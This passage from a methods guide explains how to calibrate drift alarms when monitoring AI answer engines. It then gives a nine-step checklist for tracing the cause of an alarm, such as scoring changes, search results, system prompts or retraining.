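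To calibrate the whole monitor at once, the auditor can use past data to simulate years without drift. After removing any trend, the auditor draws blocks of several consecutive weeks at random and joins them into new years, using the same weeks for all 36 series. This keeps most of the correlation between neighbouring weeks and between topics. The auditor then chooses the threshold at which only 5% of the simulated years contain an alarm in any series. The threshold can't be more reliable than the past data used to set it, so an auditor with three months of data should report alarms as provisional.

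Some methods guarantee a low false-alarm rate however often the auditor checks. They keep a running score that starts at 1. If nothing has changed, the score isn't expected to grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) starts from a score of this kind to detect models that get stuck in repetition. But its working version has a floor that resets the score, as a CUSUM does. Each reset creates another opportunity for a false alarm, so the guarantee no longer holds, and the paper says that users have to measure the false-alarm rate in practice.

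### What to check after an alarm

On the day of an alarm, the auditor should collect extra answers to the affected questions and save the cited pages before diagnosing the cause, because some of the evidence may disappear within days. The checks below begin with the auditor's own tools because faults there are common, easy to find and embarrassing to publish. In the running example, the share of contested answers has risen from 40% to 50% over a year.

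1. Rescore the January answers with today's parser and judge. If they now come out at 44% instead of 40%, changes in the scoring probably explain about 4 of the 10 points. Then check whether the answers of a stored open model, questioned through the same script all year, rose too. The log should show any failed requests, switched data providers, changed locations or usage limits. Spliced series need a check as well. The AI Watchman website has a chart that imitates ChatGPT by using GPT-4.1 for July 2025 and GPT-5 from August, so a jump between those months doesn't show that either model changed.

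2. Repeat the questions that moved most, with perhaps 50 new draws each, along with some that didn't move. Only the new draws should count towards the size of the current difference, because the most extreme questions were partly extreme by chance. Kaplan chose self-interest for further study after it fell by about 18 points in a first run. With newly written questions, the fall was 12 points.

3. Compare the same questions on both dates, and count missing answers separately. For a fall in citations, this is also the point to check whether the sources are missing or only displayed differently.

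4. Date the change and see how widely it occurred. The last zero on the CUSUM chart gives a starting point, and daily runs or saved answers can narrow it down. If several companies' engines moved in the same week, news, the web or the auditor's tools are more likely causes than one company's new model. If only one engine moved, the auditor should look at its release notes, published prompts and search suppliers.

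5. Find out whether the facts changed. A new ruling on fluoride could justify the new answers about fluoride but not new answers about vaccines. Questions about settled history or procedure serve as controls.

6. Compare the saved copies of the cited pages with the current pages, and ask publishers for their server logs where possible. The dates don't have to match exactly, because engines can react to a changed page days later.

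7. Test the search layer by replaying the question several times with the pages saved in January and several times with June's. If the current model writes the June answer from both, new search results can't be the whole explanation. An auditor who uses an API model in place of a closed product should first check that it reproduces the product's current answers.

8. Replay the old prompt to separate the model from its instructions. If the old model is still available, run both prompts on both models. Without it, the auditor can't rule out retraining.

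9. Publish the cause with the evidence for it, and leave the rest unexplained. A company's announcement that matches the date, together with a replay that reproduces the change, is strong evidence. A date that matches a news event is weak evidence. In the running example, the auditor might report that scoring caused about 4 points of the rise, a new system prompt about 3, and that the cause of the other 3 is unknown.
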